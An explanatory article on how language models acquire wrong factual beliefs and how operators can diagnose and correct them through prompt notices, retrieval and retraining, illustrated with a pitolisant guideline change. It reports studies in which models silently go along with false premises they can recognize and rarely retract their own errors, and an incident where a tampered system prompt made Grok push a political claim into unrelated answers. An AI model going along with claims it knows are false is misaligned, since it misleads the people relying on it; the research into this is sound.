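# Correcting a language model's wrong beliefs by retraining, fine-tuning or retrieval

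## How a model comes to hold a wrong belief, and how it can be corrected from outside

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by running an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, through a neural network and adjusting the network until its predictions improve. The finished model can answer questions about medicine, law or geography without looking anything up, but some of its answers reflect wrong beliefs. A wrong belief is a false claim that a model asserts and acts on consistently across differently worded questions. For example, a model may keep recommending a drug dose that a newer guideline has withdrawn, however a doctor words the question. The people who run the model usually cannot find the part of the network responsible, so they try to correct the belief from outside, by changing the text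 the model receives before it answers or by training it further.

### From text to parametric knowledge

Training begins with text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. Given "The capital of France is", an untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over tens of thousands of tokens. The training text continues with "Paris", so the training program computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to "Paris". The loss falls from 4.6 at a probability of 1% to 0.7 at 50%. The program then calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output, would affect the loss. These calculations give the gradient, which the program uses to adjust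 the weights slightly so that the loss falls. It repeats this procedure over trillions of tokens.

Training once on the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" makes a model only slightly more likely to complete it correctly, and doesn't file "Paris" under "France". Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked this process by adding passages about invented people and governments to the training data of an open model. Each encounter raised the probability of the invented fact, which then fell as the model trained on other text. The share of the gain that survived fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training steps, so about as much was lost between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000. If a fact appears often enough, its probability rises more at each encounter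 than it falls in between, and the model eventually gives the fact as its answer.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without relying on information in the prompt. ("Parameter" is another word for weight, and the prompt is the text a model receives before it answers.) After pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, and then release it. After release, the weights and the parametric knowledge stay fixed unless someone trains the model again.

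### False text, old text and rare facts

Training rewards a language model for predicting text accurately, whether or not the text is true. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched open training collections for debunked medical claims. In Dolma, one of the largest, they sampled documents in which "fluoride" appears near "cancer". Of those that took a side, 61% supported the claim that fluoridated water causes cancer. The figure was 66% for the claim that magnet therapy treats arthritis. Most of the support for such claims came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. A model trained on this material learns both the claim and its refutation and can produce either. Jia and colleagues also found a correlation between the share of documents supporting a claim and how likely a model was to repeat it, but they had only twelve claims, and a correlation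 cannot establish the cause.

Other text was correct when it was written but has since gone out of date. The Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has examined more than once whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. Its 2011 review concluded that larger trials were needed to tell. Its 2019 review concluded that the drugs may help, but that the benefit may be small and must be weighed against the risk of resistance. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) use these reviews in *Facts Fade Fast* as an example of a changed conclusion. They found that Dolma mentions older Cochrane reviews more often than newer ones, since the older ones have had longer to spread across the web. They suspect that these extra mentions cause models to learn the older conclusions more strongly.

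Pretraining does little to teach a model which of two conflicting claims is newer. Models treat all their training text as if it came from the same moment, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). New text also rarely mentions what it replaces. An article that names a company's new head need not add that the previous one no longer holds the post, and *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) points out that a model trained on such updates can end up confirming both versions. Sometimes a model has learned the newer fact but still gives the older one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes models that name a former office-holder by default and the current one when the question opens with a date. Models can also favour newer information, as in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*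 (2026), where they recalled current guidelines much better than superseded ones.

A model can be wrong even when every sentence in its training text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical argument for this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's from everybody else's, and each person has 364 plausible wrong dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The fading that Chang and colleagues observed may explain how this happens in practice. They hypothesize that when a fact appears too rarely, the model may lose what it gained from one encounter before the next.

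Many of these errors are guesses rather than wrong beliefs, though. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates. A model forms a wrong belief about a rare fact only if it puts the same, more common answer in its place every time, as when it always gives the usual adult dose of a drug for an uncommon condition that requires a different one.

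### What counts as a belief

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have beliefs in the sense that people do, but correcting a model doesn't require settling this. "Belief" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a behavioural criterion proposed by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs that claim, or text that agrees with it, when asked about it directly.

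Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn the idea into something measurable. They put sixteen differently framed questions to a model about the same case, for example a patient who may have chronic kidney disease. Some questions ask for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers they infer a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and they use it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision the prediction is

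logit Pr(yes) = *a* + *b* · logit(*z*), where logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Each question has its own constants *a* and *b*, and when *b* is positive, the model should say yes more often as *z* rises. "Belief" is a useful description of what the model does if *z* alone predicts the whole set of answers well, but it explains nothing if the answers don't vary together.

Such a test should include decisions because a model's decisions can differ from its statements. Tian and Rizoiu found in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) that training models on false documents changed their direct answers far more than their later choices. Similarly, a corrected model could state the new guideline but still draft the prescription according to the old one.

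*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out to measure belief depth, the extent to which a model uses a trained-in fact in related reasoning, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents ordinary knowledge. A model with a shallow belief repeats the fact when asked but ignores it in a task or drops it when a user objects.

### Why nobody can fix the fault like a line of code

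A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can open the source code and change the faulty line. Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student at Stanford, contrasted this with language models in a February 2023 interview with the university's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023) paraphrases him as saying that developers do not know which of a model's billions of parameters to change when it makes a mistake. Researchers have since learned a good deal about where networks store facts, and their findings mostly explain why such mistakes are hard to correct.

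Much of a model's factual recall uses layers of small units called neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simplified example in which one neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and another represents "in San Francisco". A single large weight between them would store the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco, and anyone who found that weight could change it.

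A real network spreads each fact over many of these neurons, each of which also takes part in many other facts. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, to show why the neurons can't each be reserved for one fact. Google trained the model on about two trillion tokens, but it has fewer than a quarter of a million of these neurons, with 9,216 in each of its 26 layers. Changing the weights involved in recalling one drug's dose may therefore disturb answers about unrelated subjects.

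Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found exceptions to the scattering: single neurons that act as access points to what a model can recall about a well-known person or place. The evidence is clear in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and weaker in the six others they examined. Even in a clear case, an operator can't remove just one false belief by suppressing the neuron, because this also blocks recall of the true facts about that person or place.

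Ordinary training doesn't require finding where a fact is stored, because the gradient specifies a change to every weight at once. But it can change the network too little or too much. Mitchell gave the example of Rishi Sunak, then the new British prime minister. A network changed too little names Sunak only in reply to one particular wording, while one changed too much also names him when someone asks for the prime minister of India. Some researchers try to alter only the weights they think store a fact, which is called direct editing. Operators more often use one of four other methods.

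### The four routes

The quickest correction is a notice in the system prompt, the text that the operator places before every conversation. For example, the operator might write that a guideline changed in March and state what it now recommends. The operator only needs to be able to set that text, which a business that rents a model over the internet normally can. The correction applies from the next conversation until the operator deletes the notice. The model's weights don't change, so the model can still produce the old claim in any conversation that lacks the notice. A long list of notices also takes up room in every prompt, including the many unrelated ones.

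Retrieval augmentation, often called RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), supplies the text only when a question calls for it. A search program finds relevant passages in a document store and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The operator needs control of the software around the model and a store that somebody keeps up to date, but not access to the weights. Retrieval especially suits rare facts, because one good document in the store can replace thousands of mentions in the training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) recommends it for that reason. As with the notice, the parametric knowledge remains, and the retrieved passage may contradict it. Vladika and colleagues warn that in such a knowledge conflict, a model may reject the passage and fall back on what it learned in training.

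Mitchell compared a model whose corrections are stored outside its weights to a student who still has the wrong idea but carries a notebook of corrections. He was describing two systems from his own laboratory that override a model's answers, but the comparison fits retrieval just as well. The remaining methods try to change the model itself.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small dataset. For a factual correction, the dataset may contain questions with the corrected answers, or documents that take the corrected fact for granted. The operator needs either the weights, which anyone can download for some models, or a provider that offers fine-tuning as a service. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small, removable set of added weights. For a table of weights *W*, the adapted model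 uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin tables whose product has the same shape as *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds almost 17 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Removing the added weights restores the original model exactly, but while they are in place they contribute to every answer, whatever the subject.

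The milder form of retraining is continued pretraining, which resumes the original next-word training on new or corrected text. The medical model BioMistral, for example, is an existing general model with further pretraining on biomedical papers. The method requires the weights, a large body of suitable text and far more computing power than a small fine-tuning run. It overlaps with fine-tuning, and *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) carries it out through LoRA, which determines where the change is stored but not which text is used. Because continued pretraining starts from the old weights, the new text has to outweigh what the model learned from the old text. Only retraining from scratch on a cleaned collection avoids this, because it keeps nothing of the old model. It is also the most expensive option, and almost no one can do it except the original developer,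 who has the full training collection.

Training on new text tends to weaken a model's existing abilities, for the same reason that the invented facts faded in Chang and colleagues' experiment. The usual precaution is replay, which mixes earlier training text into the new training. Operators who never had the earlier text need a substitute. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) save the original model's answers to a set of general instructions, then train on the sum of two losses, *L*(new facts) + *λ* · *L*(replay). The second term grows as the model's predictions on the saved answers drift away from the original model's, and *λ* sets how much that drift counts. If the earlier text or the saved answers contain the superseded guideline, the model trains on both the mistake and its correction, so the operator has to search the replay material for the old claim before using it.

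## Diagnosing the error and writing down the correction

Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a doctor that pitolisant, a drug for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, is for adults only. That was true in the United States until June 2024, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lowered the minimum age from 18 to 6. The change is one of 125 real guideline updates that Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected in *FineTuneBench*, a test of commercial fine-tuning services.

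The chatbot's answer could have any of five causes. The model may wrongly believe that the minimum age is 18. It may have no information about the age and be guessing. It may have learned the new age but fail to recall it. It may be able to state the new age when asked but not mention it when a doctor's request assumes the old one. Or a retrieval system may have put an outdated passage in the prompt. An operator who can't see inside the model can usually tell these apart by asking for the same fact in different ways.

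| Cause | Typical pattern of answers | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief | The same wrong answer in every wording and every sample | Supply the correct fact in the prompt; train the model if it overrides the fact |
| Missing fact | Answers vary between samples; multiple choice is close to chance | Retrieval, or training on text that contains the fact |
| Failed recall | Wrong at first, but right after reasoning or in multiple choice | Let the model reason before it answers |
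| Fact not volunteered | Right when asked directly, but silent about the error during a task | A separate step that checks the claims in a request |
| Faulty passage | Right without the retrieved passage, wrong with it | Correct the document store or the search |

### Wrong belief or missing fact

Each test should start in a fresh conversation, because a model may be repeating a mistake it picked up from the user. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, chose questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, then contradicted it for up to four turns until it adopted a particular false answer. In a controlled comparison, Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, then answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the whole conversation still in the prompt, and 42 when a short neutral exchange replaced the argument. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same comparison showed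 no statistically significant difference, but starting a new conversation takes almost no effort.

The operator then asks the question in several wordings and samples several answers to each. The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, should be above zero. At zero, a model tends to repeat the same answer, so a guess can look like a belief. Above zero, a model that believes the minimum age is 18 will still answer 18 nearly every time, while one that lacks the fact will tend to vary, like the model that gave Kalai three different birthdays. Some guesses are consistent, though, and 18 is an obvious guess for any drug. To check for this, the operator can also ask about a drug with an invented name. If the model answers 18 for that too, it may have learned nothing about pitolisant in particular.

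Multiple choice gives more detail. The operator offers 6, 12, 16 and 18 and checks the probability the model gives each option, or counts its choices over repeated samples if the provider doesn't return probabilities. The operator should change the order of the options between trials, since a model may favour a position. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, put the right answer in each of four positions twice over eight trials. A model that gives 18 a probability of 95% in every order is firmly committed to it, and one that gives each option about 25% has no basis for choosing. If 18 gets 55% and 6 gets 40%, the model has probably learned both ages.

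### Facts the model has learned but does not recall

Calderon and colleagues also tested whether models had stored facts, without examining the models' weights. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. They counted a fact as encoded if the model supplied it in more than half of its gradable attempts. To count it as known, they also required the model to pass four ordinary questions, two in each direction. For example, a model had to say where the band Oasis played its first gig and which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club.

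The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26–34% of them. Recall was worst for facts from rarely visited pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of these facts and 99.5% of those from popular pages, but it recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 85% of the popular ones. When models trained to reason were allowed to do so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. A wrong answer that becomes right after reasoning therefore points to failed recall, and turning reasoning on may be enough to fix it. Success in multiple choice is another sign of failed recall, since most of the models had more trouble producing the answers to reversed questions than to direct ones but recognized both about equally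 well.

These figures don't apply to a changed guideline, because Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that change over time. A model whose training text ends before June 2024 can't have learned of that month's approval. If the text is newer, the model may have learned both ages and give the outdated one by default, as happened with former office-holders in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. Opening the question with "As of 2026" tests for this.

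A stricter test requires the operator to write the start of the model's answer, which open models allow. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. A random first token made accuracy worse, so the gain came from the right cue. The correct token fixed about two-thirds of the errors where it was already the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third where it ranked below the top thousand. The test suits names better than numbers, because the first token of a number can reveal the whole answer, as "6" would for pitolisant.

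### Facts the model does not volunteer

A model that can state the right age may still help a doctor who has it wrong without correcting the mistake. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, wrote 300 false premises, such as the one in a request to summarize Einstein's Nobel Prize speech for his theory of relativity. (He won for his work on the photoelectric effect.) They presented each false claim alone, then placed it inside an ordinary task with a background (such as writing a thesis), a required output and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments. The suppression rate is the share of claims that a model corrected when they were presented alone but went along with inside a task.

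| Model | Corrected on its own | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% |

The rates probably overstate how often a single request would go uncorrected. Chen and colleagues tried up to ten task versions of each claim and appear to have counted it as suppressed once the model left it uncorrected in any version, though the median number needed was only one to four. Some of the models were also partly following the instruction against unrequested comments. Still, the paired design shows that the models had the knowledge to object. Chen and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5-9B treated false claims as about equally improbable within a task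 and on their own. This is weaker evidence, because the same sentence tends to be about equally improbable wherever it appears.

Training such a model on the right age would teach it something it can already state. Adding a fact-checking instruction to the system prompt helps only a little. It led Qwen3.5-9B to correct 20.5% of 134 claims it had previously left uncorrected, and it didn't help Llama 3.1 8B at all. Chen and colleagues raised Qwen's figure to 58% by adjusting its internal activations as it wrote, but its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 78% to 61%. Operators without access to the weights could instead extract the claims from a request and give each one to the model separately. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, but all eight models corrected at least 80% of the claims when given them one at a time.

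Models also often fail to retract their own errors. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) asked three small models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where she was born. They kept the wrong answers that the model's own replies contradicted, then had the model continue writing after each one to see whether it would retract the answer. Retraction rates ranged from 1.5% to 26%. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which retract much more often.

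They then used a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true. The probe was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it predicted well which answers the model would retract. So when answering, the models often treated a claim as true even though their other answers contradicted it. In Chen and colleagues' account, by contrast, the model recognizes the error but goes along with it anyway.

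Training can improve this behaviour. After Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to state whether each answer was correct, it retracted 85% of its wrong answers to questions like the one about politicians, up from 26%. However, 22% of its retractions were of correct answers, up from 10%. A less expensive option for an operator is to ask follow-up questions in a separate conversation. If the chatbot drafts a letter refusing pitolisant to a 7-year-old but gives the minimum age as 6 when asked directly, it doesn't need to learn the age.

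### Faulty passages and the source of a belief

If the chatbot uses retrieval, the operator should read the passage it received and repeat the question with retrieval switched off. If the answer is right without the passage and wrong with it, the fault is probably in the document store or in the search that chose the document. But a model that also has the age wrong will fail both ways, so the operator should then supply a passage known to be correct. If the answer becomes right, the operator may only need to keep good text in the prompt. If the model still answers 18, it is overriding the passage, and a notice or better retrieval may not be enough.

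Knowing which training text a wrong belief came from would also help, especially before retraining. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds. However, it needs the complete training data, which most developers keep private, and Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the answer. Small changes in wording can also hide the source. In tests on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke up the longer matches, so the true source no longer ranked first. Similarly, a word-for-word search could miss the source if a model trained on "for adults only" writes "patients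 under 18 should not take it".

### Writing the correction as four sets of questions

Once the tests point to a wrong belief, the operator has to write down the exact correction, which may take more than changing the minimum age from 18 to 6. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine, in *FDA approves Wakix for cataplexy in pediatric narcolepsy*, reports that the FDA approved pitolisant (Wakix) for adults with excessive daytime sleepiness in 2019 and for adults with cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle tone, in 2020. In June 2024 the FDA extended the sleepiness approval to children from age 6, but Kuntz (2024), in *Approved sNDA*, reported that it did not approve the application for cataplexy in children. The current label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026), covers both conditions from age 6, after a change in February 2026.

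Wu and colleagues test the update with a question about a 7-year-old who has both sleepiness and cataplexy, and their corrected answer is that pitolisant is an option. In 2024 the FDA's approval covered only the child's sleepiness. A written correction therefore needs to state the country, condition and date: "As of February 2026, the FDA approves pitolisant for excessive daytime sleepiness or cataplexy in people with narcolepsy aged 6 and older."

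The correction should probably also include the dose. Adults start on 8.9 mg a day and children on 4.45 mg, so a model that learned only the new age might recommend twice the right starting dose for a child. The operator can then turn the correction into four sets of questions.

| Set | Example | Right answer | Should the fix change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, reworded | How old must a US patient be to take pitolisant for narcolepsy? | At least 6 | Yes |
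| Implication | A 7-year-old with narcolepsy has tolerated other drugs poorly. Is pitolisant an option in the US? | Yes | Yes |
| Neighbour | Does the FDA's approval of pitolisant cover a 5-year-old? | No | No |
| Unrelated | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | No |

Implication questions are questions whose right answers change because the corrected fact changed. They test whether the model can use the new age as well as repeat it, so the set should include tasks such as drafting a treatment plan or picking the eligible patients from a list. A question about the highest dose for a 30 kg child (17.8 mg) belongs in the set only if the correction includes the dosing rules, because nobody could work out the dose from the new age alone.

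Neighbour questions are on similar subjects, but their right answers should stay the same. They show whether a correction has spread too far, for example if the model now gives 6 as the minimum age for every narcolepsy drug. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Approves First Drug to Treat the Orexin Deficit in Narcolepsy Type 1* (2026) lists modafinil, solriamfetol and sodium oxybate among the other treatments, and the operator can take the right answers from their current labels. The newest drug, oveporexton, is a good test because the FDA (2026) approved it for adults only, but many models won't have learned about it because the approval dates from August 2026. Unrelated questions cover everything else the chatbot does, such as arithmetic, summaries and other areas of medicine.

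### Why the questions come before the fix

The operator should write all four sets before trying any fix and run them on the uncorrected model. This gives a baseline and shows which questions are worth keeping. Wu and colleagues kept only the medical questions on which a model did not already follow the updated guideline. For the neighbour and unrelated sets, the operator should keep only questions the model already answers correctly, because a question it already gets wrong can't reveal new damage. A single right answer may be luck and could turn wrong on the next run even if nothing has changed, so the operator should sample each question several times before keeping it.

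Writing the questions early also keeps the test fair. Someone who has already seen a corrected model's answers may choose questions that it passes, or decide that the ones it fails were unreasonable. If the questions exist before training, the operator can keep them out of the training material. Otherwise a fine-tuned model could pass by memorizing their wording. A model with a notice in its prompt would not have this advantage, so the two scores would not be comparable.

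## Supplying the correct fact at answer time

Once the correction and test questions are ready, the operator can start by putting the correct fact in the prompt, either as a fixed notice or through retrieval. This is the cheapest fix, but it works only when the model follows that text rather than its parametric knowledge.

### Notices in the system prompt

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps in *System Prompts*, so anyone can read how it words its corrections. The prompt for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, two models from 2025, includes a notice that Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris in the November 2024 US presidential election and took office on January 20, 2025. The model may give these facts if someone asks about the election, but it should not mention them "unless it is relevant to the user's query".

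The election took place before the models' stated knowledge cutoff at the end of January 2025, so their training text probably contained some reports of it. Anthropic doesn't explain why it added the notice. One likely reason is that the older fact appeared in the training text far more often than the newer one, as with the Cochrane reviews.

A notice like this is needed only while the weights it corrects are in use. Claude Haiku 4.5, which has the same stated cutoff, still had the election notice in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026). Anthropic left the notice out of Claude Opus 4.7's system prompt in April 2026, which daily.dev attributes to the newer model's January 2026 cutoff.

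Anthropic's second case concerns events these models could not have learned about in training. On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company disabled both for all customers. It said in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was complying with an export control order. Access returned on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Haiku 4.5 prompt has a general rule against confirming or denying events after the cutoff, so without a notice the model might have refused to confirm the suspension.

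The notice gives the dates of the release, the suspension, the end of the controls and the return of access, and links to Anthropic's statement. According to the notice, the model knows about these events only from the notice itself and should look for newer information when it can search. Here again, the model uses the facts only under a certain condition. It confirms them "if asked", and "doesn't deny the suspension happened". Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these prompts, found the same notice in the prompt for Claude Opus 5.

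The Haiku 4.5 prompt also corrects an outdated fact. It has the model refer people with eating disorders to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead of the one run by NEDA, another American charity, because NEDA's line no longer exists. Because the prompt names the old helpline as well as the new one, the model should be less likely to offer both.

For children's medicines, Anthropic bars the model from relying on what it learned in training. The model may state a child's dose only if a search found the product's label or the user shared it. Otherwise it refers the person to a pharmacist or the child's doctor. A clinic could adopt a similar rule instead of writing a notice for every drug, but its chatbot would then give no dose whenever the search failed.

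A clinic should be careful about copying the condition "if asked", because a doctor who requests a letter refusing pitolisant to a 7-year-old hasn't asked about the minimum age. Chen and colleagues found that models often don't correct a false premise when it is part of a task. A condition based on relevance covers both direct questions and tasks like this letter. The notice might give the written correction and then add: "Pitolisant is no longer for adults only. Apply this, and point out any conflict with it, whenever a request involves treating narcolepsy. Otherwise do not mention it."

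Someone also has to keep the notices up to date and put them everywhere the model runs. Between October 23 and November 9, 2026, Anthropic changed the newest models named in the Haiku 4.5 prompt from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic says its system prompt updates don't apply to its API, which other businesses use to access its models, so a clinic that builds a chatbot on Claude through the API gets the same weights without the notices.

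### Notices that affect unrelated conversations

A badly handled notice can affect every conversation. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. VentureBeat cites a question about why business software is hard to replace, and 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) cites a baseball podcast's request for a player's statistics.

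xAI's explanation was that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt early on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't disclose the wording of the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the instruction lacked a condition like Anthropic's or Grok ignored one.

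In July 2025 xAI looked for the cause of another fault in Grok's replies by running ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. According to its account, quoted in Willison (2025), the fault came from three lines, including an instruction to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. Few people would have suspected that line from reading it, so an operator should run the neighbour and unrelated questions with and without each new notice, however harmless it looks.

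### How retrieval works

A single correction fits easily in a system prompt, but retrieval is more practical for a large set, such as the 125 guideline updates that Wu and colleagues collected.

The system first splits its documents into passages, often a few hundred words long, because a complete drug label covers too many subjects for a search to match precisely. Splitting can separate a statement from its conditions. If one passage ends with the heading "Cataplexy" and the next begins "patients aged 6 and older", neither passage states the full approved use. Repeating the document's title, section heading and date in each passage reduces this problem.

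The system then indexes the passages. A keyword index records which passages contain each word. For each passage, an embedding index stores a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that a neural network computes from the text. The network gives similar vectors to passages with similar meanings.

When a question arrives, the system searches the index. Keyword search favours passages that contain the question's rarer words, such as "pitolisant". Embedding search computes a vector *q* for the question and compares it with each passage's vector *p*, usually by cosine similarity:

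similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|).

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This method can match a question about a 7-year-old with a passage about "paediatric patients", although the two share no words. Some systems use both methods, including the one in *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

Neither method checks whether a passage is true. Ye and colleagues took 5,000 facts and produced a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence for each. A small embedding model gave all three kinds of sentence overlapping vectors, and a larger one separated them only partly. An old label that restricts pitolisant to adults may therefore rank as high as the current one. The operator needs to remove outdated documents from the store or filter them by date.

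Finally, the system adds the question and the best few passages to the prompt, usually with an instruction to rely on the passages, and the model writes its answer.

### How often the answer is right

Retrieval can fail in the search or in the answer. A simple formula combines the two:

P(right) = *r* · *f* + (1 − *r*) · *m*.

Here *r* is the chance that the search finds the right passage, *f* is the chance that the model answers correctly with it, and *m* is the chance that the model answers correctly without it.

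*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic values for *f* and *m*. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 74% of single-step questions correctly with the right passages and 32% without any passages. If the search finds the right passage 90% of the time, the model should answer 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.32, or about 70%, of the questions correctly.

The result is worse for wrong beliefs, because a model that always gives the old answer has an *m* of about zero. Its *f* is probably lower too. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) reports the same results for Qwen. It also reports that, with the right passages, the model answered 94% of the questions it could already answer alone, so it must have answered only about 65% of the others: (74.35 − 0.3167 × 94.02) / 0.6833 ≈ 65. If *m* is zero and *f* is 0.65,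 the overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.65, or about 59%. Perfect search would raise it only to 65%. With search still at 90%, a model that used the right passage 95% of the time would reach about 86%.

These figures are rough. Some of the questions Qwen got wrong on its own involved missing facts rather than wrong beliefs, and the scoring required an exact match with the reference answer, so some failures may be only differences in wording. The formula also uses averages, which don't account for the possibility that questions that are hard to search for are also hard to answer.

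### When the passage contradicts the model

In some studies of knowledge conflict, models mostly kept to their own answers, while in others they accepted a contradicting passage if it was coherent and convincing. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) argue that much of this disagreement comes from the tasks researchers chose.

They started with questions that have at least two documented answers. They asked each model in several wordings whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then prepared three kinds of passage: one that agreed with the model, one that gave the other documented answer, and one that GPT-4o had rewritten to be implausible. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder thrown out by an impact, the second passage attributes them to the pull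 of Mars's gravity and the third to a dance party.

Sun and colleagues used these passages in five tasks. The model had to copy a sentence from the passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from its own knowledge alone, combine the two, or answer from a pair of contradictory passages. Conflict made little difference to copying but reduced accuracy in the other tasks.

When told to use only the supplied passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with the model's existing beliefs. Sun and colleagues call this the largest gap among their six models, but their detailed results show a larger one for Qwen2.5-14B, which fell from 90.5% to 44%. The instruction did not stop either model from using what it had learned in training.

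Plausibility had its clearest effect when the models had to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 33.7% when the passage gave a plausible alternative, and 71.8% when the alternative was implausible. It followed the implausible passages much less often, probably because a model's next-token probabilities depend on the whole prompt and on everything stored in the weights. The gravity explanation contradicts one thing the model has learned about Phobos. The dance party also contradicts what it has learned about moons and parties, so that answer is even less probable.

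One exception to this pattern is Mistral-7B, a small model, which scored 38.5% with implausible passages and 28.9% with plausible ones when told to use only the passage. Still, a model whose training text contains only the old fact may treat a true correction as implausible, especially if the change was large.

An operator can partly overcome this resistance by changing the prompt. Sun and colleagues expanded the plausible passages to explain why the new answer was correct. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on the passage-only task from 73.2% to 90.5%, the same as its score without any conflict. It didn't help OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Repeating the original passage until it was as long as the explained version worked about as well or better. For pitolisant, the passage could explain that the FDA extended the approval in 2024 and again in 2026.

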